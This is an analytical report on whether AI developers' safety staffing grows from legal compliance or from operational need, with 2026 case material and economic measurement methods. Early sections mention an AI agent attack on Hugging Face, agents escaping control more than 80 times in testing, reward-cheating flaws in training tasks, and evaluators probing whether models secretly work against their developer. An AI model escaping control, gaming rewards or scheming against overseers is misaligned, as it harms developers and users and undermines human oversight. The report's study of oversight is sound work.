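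OpenAI has since changed the instructions. Its most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone has to be available to answer these alerts, but software does most of the monitoring. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also expects AI models to do most security work soon. After an accident, a developer's spending on safety could therefore rise much faster than the number of its safety staff.

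Human review limited how quickly Anthropic could train its models. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Software checks the tasks for flaws, such as a way to earn the reward by cheating, and a person decides what to do about each task it flags. By spring 2026, flaws were appearing faster than Anthropic could remove them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.

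After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of it had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks were still waiting for staff to review them by hand. More reviewers would probably have shortened the delay, so Anthropic had an operational reason to hire them. Review quality also mattered, because reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

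### Departures and reorganisation at OpenAI

OpenAI lost safety specialists in the same months. Stan (2026) reported on 11 July, in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, that head of safety Johannes Heidecke was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack ten days later, so the change was not a response to public criticism of the attack.

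The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, senior staff in other teams took over its work on biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI described staff cuts as "streamlining" before its stock market listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that such a move can put risk analysts closer to the engineers who build the systems. If the analysts kept the same duties, the number of safety staff would not have changed.

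In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an outside reviewer of the attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the researchers' safety concerns were the reason. Korbak says the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and he believes the real cause was his safety warnings.

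Three people are a small part of OpenAI's safety staff, but they had specialist knowledge that a production engineer would need time to learn. OpenAI's total safety staff could have grown in 2026 because engineers moved to security, even if fewer people were studying why its models misbehave.

### Outside evaluators

Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out the first outside review of the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI. They had AI agents do much of the analysis because there was so much material, and they acknowledged that the agents were less reliable than human researchers.

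On 16 November OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms. Apollo will send six people for four months, equal to two full-time employees for a year. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

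Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. If it had, the same researchers would have counted as OpenAI staff.

These evaluators will not appear in OpenAI's staff count. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. For example, OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's team can speak to. The evaluators therefore cannot fully replace safety staff who can talk freely to colleagues. All four arrangements are also pilots that OpenAI could let lapse.

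### What the pauses cost

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and parts of the development and release of Astra, its next major model, were late. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack. OpenAI may therefore have lost much of what it spent training that model.

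OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" without giving an amount. The accident was only one cause. On 7 August the company also determined that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards.

Even without an exact amount, the pauses show why a developer might hire safety staff for purely financial reasons. Let L be the cost of a pause, d the amount by which one more employee reduces the yearly chance of a pause, and w the yearly cost of that employee. The hire pays for itself when

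d × L > w

If a pause costs $200 million and an employee costs $1 million a year (both figures are invented), the employee has to reduce the annual chance of a pause by only half a percentage point to cover that cost. Avoiding a pause saves less if the company can use its computers for other work in the meantime, as OpenAI did when it continued smaller training runs. It saves more if an accident would also lead to lawsuits or lost sales.

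Neither company mentions losing customers in its August posts, so there is little evidence of how much trust they lost over the incidents. Legal liability is easier to document. California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices the state considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to all businesses, so a developer would have reason to prevent such accidents even without SB 53.

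The pauses were also partly voluntary. A damaged reactor cannot produce electricity, but OpenAI could have kept training its models after the attack. Its managers decided that the risk was too high, and less cautious managers might have lost less time. It is hard to tell how much of their decision came from operational need and how much from conviction.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Company decision or disclosure | Official action |
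|---|---|---|
| January | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| Early April | Anthropic begins moving engineers to security work | |
| Early summer | Most Anthropic teams meet the criteria for returning | |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face attack | |
| By 18 August | OpenAI has paused training for two weeks | EU enforcement scheduled to begin in August |
| Around August | OpenAI moves 25% of production engineers to security | |
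| September | Altman promises access for outside evaluators | California opens an investigation and issues a subpoena |
| Early October | OpenAI fires three safety researchers | |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces four outside assessors | California sues OpenAI |

Anthropic's decision in April came before both the July incidents and California's investigation, so neither can have caused it. SB 53 had been in force for three months by then, but it was still in force when the engineers returned to their old jobs, so it cannot have required their continued work. It may still have given the company a reason to make the security improvements, which lasted after the engineers left. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the company published it after its own incidents, when it had good reason to show that it had already taken security seriously.

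OpenAI paused training before California opened its formal investigation, which The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) dates to September. It probably transferred the engineers before then too, although the transfer is dated only to "around August". Other authorities may have contacted OpenAI earlier. Its managers could also expect questions from officials, since SB 53 gives developers only days to report a critical incident.

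If OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards for models at the "Critical" level in its SB 53 framework, California could have fined it for releasing Astra without them. But a fine of at most $1 million per violation would probably have cost OpenAI far less than the delay, so it is unlikely to be why OpenAI waited. The much larger fines under EU law could have mattered more.

The lawsuit did not cause OpenAI to bring in the four assessors, even though both became public on the same day. Altman had made his promise on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar one. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for the assessments (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One of the researchers fired in early October recalled that outside evaluators were negotiating with the company in the week he left. California's investigation could have sped up these talks, but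 it began in the same month as Altman's promise, and without its exact date it is unclear which came first.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September. The accord is voluntary, so it does not make the assessments a compliance obligation.

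The lawsuit could still affect how long the changes last. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has given the state little detail. If a court orders a full account, engineers who understand those incidents will have to help the lawyers prepare it. If the court also orders permanent changes to testing, OpenAI may have to keep reassigned staff on security work, whereas Anthropic sent its own back to their old teams.

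## How to separate compliance work from substantive safety work

To work out how far compliance obligations drive the growth of safety teams, a researcher needs to know how the staff spend their time and whether the company would employ them without the law. Anthropic has published how many engineers it moved to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, but not how they divided their time between fixing weaknesses and preparing documents for regulators. Economists can estimate reasonably well how much labour companies devote to compliance. Estimating what a company would have done without a law is much harder, especially when the law covers only a handful of companies.

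### Estimates from job descriptions

US companies do not report how much labour they spend on complying with regulations. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates it from two government databases. One, O*NET, describes each occupation as a list of one-sentence tasks, 19,636 in all. The other is a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces that records how many people they employ in each occupation and at what wages.

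The economists searched the task descriptions for words such as "regulation", "statute" and "compliance". They checked the matches by hand and discarded false ones, such as tasks in which "code" meant computer code. That left 829 tasks, about 4% of the total. An earlier version of the paper, by Trebbi and Zhang (2023), explains how they scored each task between 0 and 1. A task that mentions regulation directly scores 1, and one that matches only a vaguer word, such as "license", scores 0.75. If a task has several parts, only the regulatory part counts. For example, one task covers keeping up with medicine, equipment, data processing, government regulations, insurance and financing. Only one of its six parts concerns regulation, so it scores 1/6.

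They then averaged the scores for each occupation, giving more weight to its more important tasks. Compliance officers scored 0.343, which the economists interpret as 34.3% of their working hours. (The rest goes on tasks whose descriptions do not mention regulation.) A company's compliance share is the part of its wage bill that pays for such hours:

compliance share = sum of (score × staff × wage) ÷ sum of (staff × wage)

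Both sums cover all the company's occupations. Suppose a company employs one compliance officer at $80,000 and nine designers at $100,000 each, and the designers' occupation scores zero. The company's compliance share is (0.343 × 80,000) ÷ 980,000, or 2.8%.

Between 2002 and 2014, the average US firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the strictest definition and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax compliance. These figures imply 49% to 121% of the compliance hours federal agencies had estimated, so they are at least the right order of magnitude. Individual firms spent from almost nothing to more than 10%. Industry explained only about 36% of the variation between workplaces, and state and year explained almost none. Even a good average for software companies would therefore be a poor guide to a particular AI developer.

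Firms with about 500 employees had the highest compliance share, 47% above the smallest firms' and 18% above the largest firms'. Lawmakers exempt many small firms from rules, while large firms can give the work to specialists and spread fixed costs over a bigger workforce. Anthropic passed 500 employees before the end of 2024, so by this pattern its compliance share should have fallen as it grew further, even if more people were doing the work. But lawmakers wrote the AI laws for companies with large models and high revenue, regardless of headcount, so the pattern may not hold for those companies.

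Newer estimates are somewhat higher. Andrews, Turban and Tyros (2026) used a similar method in *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, written for the OECD, and found that compliance tasks took up 4.0% of US wages in 2012 and 4.2% in 2024. Australia's share stayed at about 4.5%. In Europe, where they measured employment instead of wages, the share rose from 3.7% in 2011 to 3.9% in 2023. The US figures are close to the broad estimate for the whole US economy in NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* (2023), which rose from about 3.5% in 2002 to 3.8% in 2014.

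*Time for a regulatory reset?* (Andrews, Duran-Franch and Turban, 2025) reports that compliance tasks make up only 3.2% of US employment. If they also account for 4.2% of wages, an hour of compliance work costs roughly 30% more than an average hour. The wage share therefore overstates the number of people involved, and the employment share is a better measure of headcount.

Asking workers directly gives a far larger number. Morikawa (2025), in *Compliance Costs of Government Rules and Regulations*, surveyed workers in Japan and found that nearly half did some compliance work and that this work took up nearly 20% of all labour. Japan may be more heavily regulated than the United States, but probably not by enough to explain a difference of at least fivefold. Workers may count any task that a rule affects, including work they would do without the rule. For example, regulations require nurses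 to wash their hands, but hospitals would want them to do so anyway. Applied to Anthropic, the Japanese share would equal more than 1,000 full-time jobs, while the lowest US estimate would equal about 70.

The US method would also miss much of an AI law's effect inside a developer. Each occupation has the same score at every company and in every year, so a company's compliance share changes only if its mix of occupations or its wages change. If a law required OpenAI's existing computer scientists to spend half their time on mandatory tests, the estimate would not change. The method also excludes outside lawyers and auditors. They account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite, but the share may be larger for AI developers once Illinois requires yearly outside audits.

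Job advertisements can show differences within an occupation. Trebbi and colleagues analysed 14 million advertisements and found that mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms advertising the same job. Denain and Hutcheson read AI developers' advertisements and inferred from an opening for a camera engineer that OpenAI was building a portable device. A researcher could look for compliance skills in the same way.

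### Estimates from inside the company

Baseline costing starts from the law instead of the occupation. An analyst adds up the hours the law requires and subtracts those the company would have worked anyway. The hours to subtract are hard to estimate, because the company's practices might have changed even without the law.

Records of hours worked can't show on their own how much testing a law added, because that depends on how much the developer would have done without the law. Suppose a developer spent 1,000 hours a year on testing before a law and spends 3,000 now. If testing would otherwise have stayed at 1,000 hours, the law added 2,000. If the developer now releases twice as many models, it would probably have needed 2,000 hours anyway, so the law added only 1,000. If its managers had lost interest in safety and planned to cut testing to 500 hours, the law added 2,500.

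Time records can at least replace guesses about how many hours staff spend on each kind of work. Employees record the time they spend each week on tasks such as preparing a quarterly summary for California or testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The categories have to be narrow, because a tester who records eight hours of "regulatory testing" may have spent one of those hours filling in a form. Managers may also charge ordinary safety work to compliance if that budget is easier to increase. If a researcher samples only a few normal weeks, the records will leave out the work of investigating an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

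A researcher can ask about the baseline in interviews, but the answers may be unreliable. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks. An AI tester who cannot say what a test is for is unlikely to know whether the company would run it without a law. Managers may also answer strategically. A company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for as much work as possible, while a company facing a state lawsuit would rather say it has always taken safety seriously.

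Interviewees find it harder to slant their answers when asked about specific events. A researcher could ask a tester, her manager and a company lawyer separately when a test result last delayed a release, then compare their answers with the release records.

These methods estimate the cost of compliance but don't measure whether the work prevents harm. *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation*, a review by Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang (2024), concludes that economists have made most of their progress in measuring companies' own compliance costs. They have found benefits much harder to measure, mostly because doing so requires a standard way to describe what would have happened without the regulation.

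### Safety work that does not make work safer

Research on workplace accidents offers a useful distinction. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define safety work as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as holding a safety meeting or writing a procedure. The safety of work is the prevention of injury itself. They argue that organisations substitute evidence of safety work for evidence that people are safer, which is extremely difficult to obtain. An AI developer does much the same if it cites the number of tests it ran as proof that its model is safe.

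Rae and Provan see a use for safety work that fails to prevent injuries. An organisation may need it to convince others that it is doing enough, because otherwise they might not let it operate. For example, an AI developer might publish a long safety report mainly to reassure a hospital that is thinking of buying its model. No law requires the report, so under the definitions used for AI developers it is not compliance work. It counts as operational need, even if it makes no one safer.

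The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists four types of safety work in order to criticise them. Social work affirms that safety matters, demonstrated work proves it to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the workplace. Provan and colleagues found that safety professionals concentrate on the first three, that they find physical work hard to do within their organisations, and that line managers' objectives take priority over their advice. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent of physical work would be retraining a model, limiting its access to tools or delaying its release. If AI safety staff are in a similar position, a company could employ many of them and still change little about its models.

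Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but do not make work safer. For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from Australian construction companies, their clients, regulators, unions and other bodies. One union representative described 32-page safety instructions and said he struggled to remember anything after the first few pages. An employers' representative said some companies knew nobody read these documents, so they added a card for workers to fill in that covered the same hazards. One company kept making drivers complete a journey form after it had installed equipment that tracked every vehicle's location.

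The law did not require some of this paperwork. One contractor said that almost every client now sent an outside auditor. His company dealt with four or five auditors a year, and it kept rewriting its safety system because they disagreed about what the system should contain. Lim and colleagues also cite earlier work on rules that companies made after accidents, without any legal requirement. A researcher therefore can't tell whether work was done for compliance by judging whether it was useful.

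Eighteen interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Construction companies, which would benefit from less paperwork, helped fund the research. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners disagree about what counts as clutter and that nobody has tested what happens when a company removes it. Some of it may protect people in ways the interviewees did not notice. For instance, a driver's journey form might matter if the tracking equipment fails.

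Clutter also makes it harder to learn from what happens after a law ends. According to research quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, companies rarely ask for evidence before they add a safety activity, which makes adding one easier than removing one. If Congress cancelled the state AI laws and developers kept writing the same reports, it might be because the reports are valuable or because nobody had got round to stopping them. Staff who remain after a repeal may therefore not be part of the baseline.

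### A test for a single task

Researchers can classify most tasks by asking whether the company would do the task without the rule and whether the result can change a decision. Tasks the company would do anyway belong to the baseline. The second question is a rough test of whether a task can reduce risk.

| | The result can change a decision | The result cannot change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The company would do it anyway | Substantive safety work, or joint work if a law also requires it; part of the baseline | Habit or reassurance, or compliance work if a law also requires it; part of the baseline |
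| The company would not do it without the rule | Joint work that the law added | Compliance work that the law added |

A result can change a decision only if someone has the authority to act on it and a bad result is realistically possible. TD Bank's Zelle checks fail the second condition, because customers could hardly ever move enough money to trigger them. A test can meet both conditions without ever having led to a change, just as a smoke alarm is useful in a house that has never burned. OpenAI's investigation of the alert about its agents in June 2026 passes because staff could have stopped the test, even though they wrongly let it continue.

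The decision may also be someone else's. For example, a customer might read a developer's report and decide not to let the model control the customer's computers. The test works best on individual tasks, since a report or an employee's job usually contains several tasks for which the test gives different answers.

**A model report** takes little work beyond the baseline at the leading developers. They usually publish it after deciding to release the model, when only customers, researchers or regulators can still act on the report. But drafting the report is substantive safety work if the writer finds that nobody has run an important test and the company delays the release to run it. Rearranging a finished report to match New York's list of required contents is compliance work.

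**A dangerous-capability test** is joint work if a law requires it and a bad result can delay the release or lead to stronger safeguards. At the leading developers, most of this testing is part of the baseline, but any extra days they add to meet the EU's Code of Practice are not. Repeating a test after release to complete the records would be only compliance work, unless the company was prepared to withdraw the model.

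An incident report combines tasks that belong in different categories. A developer has to find out how its agents escaped before it can stop them from escaping again, so it would investigate even without a law. Its engineers learn nothing new from filling in California's form within 15 days, and few companies would send one voluntarily. The form could still reduce risk if officials used it to warn other developers, in which case it would be joint compliance and safety work that the law had added. That depends on what the state does with the reports, so it can't be determined from the developer's records alone.

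Two people could classify the same task differently, as the Australian interviews suggest. A researcher can check this by having a tester and a lawyer classify the same list separately. If they agree on 90 of 100 tasks, the ten they disagree on give an idea of how uncertain the total is. Companies may also change their answers over time. After three years of writing a required report, managers may believe they would write it even if it weren't required.

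### An invented example

Suppose an invented AI developer grows from 2,000 to 4,000 employees while a new safety law takes effect. Its safety staff grow from 100 to 220. If the safety share had stayed at 5%, the company would have 200 safety staff:

100 × (4,000 ÷ 2,000) = 200

Company growth therefore explains 100 of the 120 new posts. The other 20 come from safety staff rising from 5% to 5.5% of the workforce.

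Time records then show how the 220 people work. Counted as full-time jobs, 8% of the work is compliance work only and 27% is joint work:

220 × 0.08 ≈ 18 people

220 × (0.08 + 0.27) = 77 people

The company has between 18 and 77 people working on compliance, depending on whether joint work counts. From the same time records, a critic of the law could cite 77 and a supporter could cite 18.

The higher safety share accounts for 20 posts and pure compliance work takes 18 people, but the figures are close only by coincidence and don't show that the law created about 20 jobs. The first figure is the difference between the team's actual size and the size it would have reached had it grown in step with the company, so it doesn't identify 20 particular people. The second measures labour, much of which may come from people who joined before the law.

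Subtracting company growth gives the law's effect only if the safety share would otherwise have stayed at 5%. Without the law, managers might have put most new money into sales and let the share fall to 3.5%, or 140 safety staff, which would make the law responsible for 80 posts. If the share would instead have stayed at 5%, but an accident had led the company to hire 20 security engineers, the law might be responsible for none.

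The time records do not show how many jobs the law created either. The joint work, which takes up 59 people's time, might all be testing that the company did before the law, and the company might have given the paperwork, which takes up 18 people's time, to existing staff. Compliance work would then take up 77 people's time even though the law had created no jobs. The law could also create jobs that involve no compliance work. If a researcher spent half her time on reports and the company hired someone to take over her experiments, the law would have caused the hiring, but the new employee's timesheet would show only research.

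### Timing, thresholds and signatories

A researcher can estimate a law's effect by comparing the companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't cover, much as Davis and Wolfram compared sold and unsold nuclear plants. Trebbi and Zhang applied this method to compliance labour in four industries, mainly to check that their measure rose and fell with regulation.

| Covered industry | Change in regulation | Comparison group | Change in compliance share relative to that group |
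|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card issuers | Law restricting fees, 2009 | Other lenders that do not take deposits | Rose |
| Oil and gas extraction | Exemptions in 2005; stricter rules after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill | Industries that buy oil and gas | Fell after 2005, rose after 2010 |
| Colleges | Government letter on sexual assault investigations, 2011 | Other training schools | Rose |
| Hospitals | Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Animal hospitals | Rose |

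In each case, the covered industry and its comparison group had followed similar trends before the change. That makes the comparison more believable, but an accident or a change in demand can still affect one group and not the other. The Affordable Care Act also gave more Americans health insurance, which could have changed hospital hiring for reasons unrelated to compliance. An oil company might have hired more safety inspectors after Deepwater Horizon even without new rules. The colleges are the most interesting case for AI developers, because a letter threatening to withdraw federal money apparently increased compliance work without a new law.

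**Timing** is the simplest method for AI developers. A researcher would count staff each month and look for a jump around a law's passage, its start or its first penalty. But companies may hire before a law starts, which can reverse the result. Suppose a law leads a company to hire four people in the year before it starts and two in the year after. Comparing the two years would suggest that the law had halved hiring. Starting the comparison earlier would solve this, but a longer period is more likely to include a major accident or another law. With only a few developers, one company's merger or reorganisation could also look like the effect of a law.

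Legal thresholds could provide a better comparison. A developer with revenue of $510 million has extra duties in California and New York that one with $490 million does not, though the two should otherwise be similar. EU law also covers some developers whose models are too small for California's law, and comparing them with developers that California's law does cover could help isolate its effect. But a reliable estimate would need dozens of companies close to the threshold, and there may be only one or two. Fast-growing companies also expect to cross the threshold within months and may hire in advance, which makes the law's effect look smaller.

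Some companies may instead stay below a threshold on purpose, for example by stopping a training run just before it uses 10²⁶ calculations. There is weak evidence of similar behaviour elsewhere in the economy. Trebbi and Zhang found that the firm size groups with the highest compliance shares tended to decline relative to other groups between 2002 and 2014, though they warn that this does not prove regulation was the cause. If AI developers do this, those just below the threshold will be unusually keen to avoid safety duties, so they would be a poor guide to what a covered company would have done without the law.

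It is easy to identify which companies signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the companies chose whether to sign. A company that already does most of the work has less to lose by signing, so its safety staff might have grown faster anyway. Meta did not sign but is still subject to the EU AI Act, so comparing it with the signatories would at best measure the effect of signing the Code, not the effect of the Act. A company that planned to sign could also have hired its testers beforehand, and a before-and-after comparison would then count that growth in the baseline.

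One non-signatory is also too few for a statistical test. Suppose safety staff grew more slowly at Meta than at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which all signed. If signing had no effect and each company was equally likely to come last, the chance of Meta coming last would be one in five. Researchers usually want a chance of less than one in 20 before ruling out luck. Even among the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025, a single non-signatory would have a one in 12 chance of coming last by luck.

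### Rules and enforcement

Trebbi and Zhang tested across the economy what the cases of three banks could not show: whether companies respond more to rules or to their enforcement. In their model, a company compares the wages of compliance workers with the fines it can avoid by employing them. The fine rises with what the rules require and falls as the company hires more compliance workers. Leaving aside the effect of company size, the best number to employ is

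R = √(p × D ÷ w)

where R is the number of compliance workers, p is the chance of an inspection, D is how much the rules require, and w is a compliance worker's wage. Doubling the rules and doubling the chance of an inspection have the same effect, an increase of about 41% in compliance staff. A headcount alone cannot show which of the two changed. If there is no chance of an inspection, the company hires nobody, however strict the law.

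To separate the two, Trebbi and Zhang used the fact that industries answer to different regulators. As an invented example, suppose 60% of a trucking company's compliance work concerns transport rules and 40% concerns environmental rules. If the transport regulator increases its requirements by 10% and the environmental regulator by 5%, the predicted increase for the company is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%

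They made the same calculation for changes in enforcement and checked which prediction better matched actual changes in compliance labour. They used each company's starting mix of regulators because a company might later change its business to avoid a strict regulator.

The rules mattered more than enforcement, especially at large companies. This counts against a simple lesson from the banks, that companies ignore a law until someone is punished. But the estimates for enforcement were less precise, and a modest rise in inspections is very different from a criminal case like HSBC's. Most companies may hire when the rules change, while a few neglect their duties until a severe penalty forces them to hire.

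The method would not yet work for AI developers. They answer to much the same few regulators, so a new rule affects most of them at once. Regulators have also enforced the safety laws too little to allow a comparison, since California's case against OpenAI relies on other laws. Once regulators impose the first fine under an AI safety law, a researcher could compare hiring at the fined company with hiring at the others. But the others may also hire in response to the fine, or even when the investigation begins, and the comparison would then understate the effect of enforcement.

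Random inspections would give clearer evidence. OECD's *Time for a regulatory reset* cites a 2012 study by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, whose title states that randomised government safety inspections reduced injuries "with no detectable job loss". A regulator responsible for four large AI developers could choose two at random each year for a detailed inspection. If inspections had no effect on safety hiring, the chance that both inspected companies would add more safety staff than the other two would be one in six, because there are six possible pairs. The chance of this happening three years in a row, with a new draw each year, would be one in 216.

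Even with this design, all four companies might hire in anticipation of being chosen, and the comparison would miss those posts. Staff hired after one inspection might also stay, so the next inspection might lead to less hiring. The design would measure the effect of being inspected, but not the effect of the law as a whole.

### Evidence on AI developers

Trebbi and his co-authors did not estimate how many safety staff an AI law has added, because their data end in 2014, before such laws existed. The OECD's economists reported results for countries, regions and US states, not individual companies. Denain and Hutcheson counted AI developers' job openings but did not link them to legal duties. Someone else may have made such an estimate, but a study covering only the months since the first of these laws took effect would face problems of timing and small numbers.

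With so few companies, tracing the history of individual posts may be more informative than comparing companies. Managers usually have to explain why they need another tester, and a request from 2024 would show what the company wanted before the laws applied. A researcher could then check when the company filled the post, what the employee did and whether the results changed any releases. Companies rarely publish such documents, but court cases can make them public. Prosecutors quoted internal messages about TD Bank's spending, and California's lawsuit may reveal similar messages from OpenAI.

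Hiring requests are biased because managers write them to get approval. A manager who wants more testers for safety reasons may cite SB 53 if she thinks the finance department is less likely to refuse a legal requirement. The law would then appear to be the reason for a post she already wanted. It might still have caused the hiring if the finance department would have refused the request without it.
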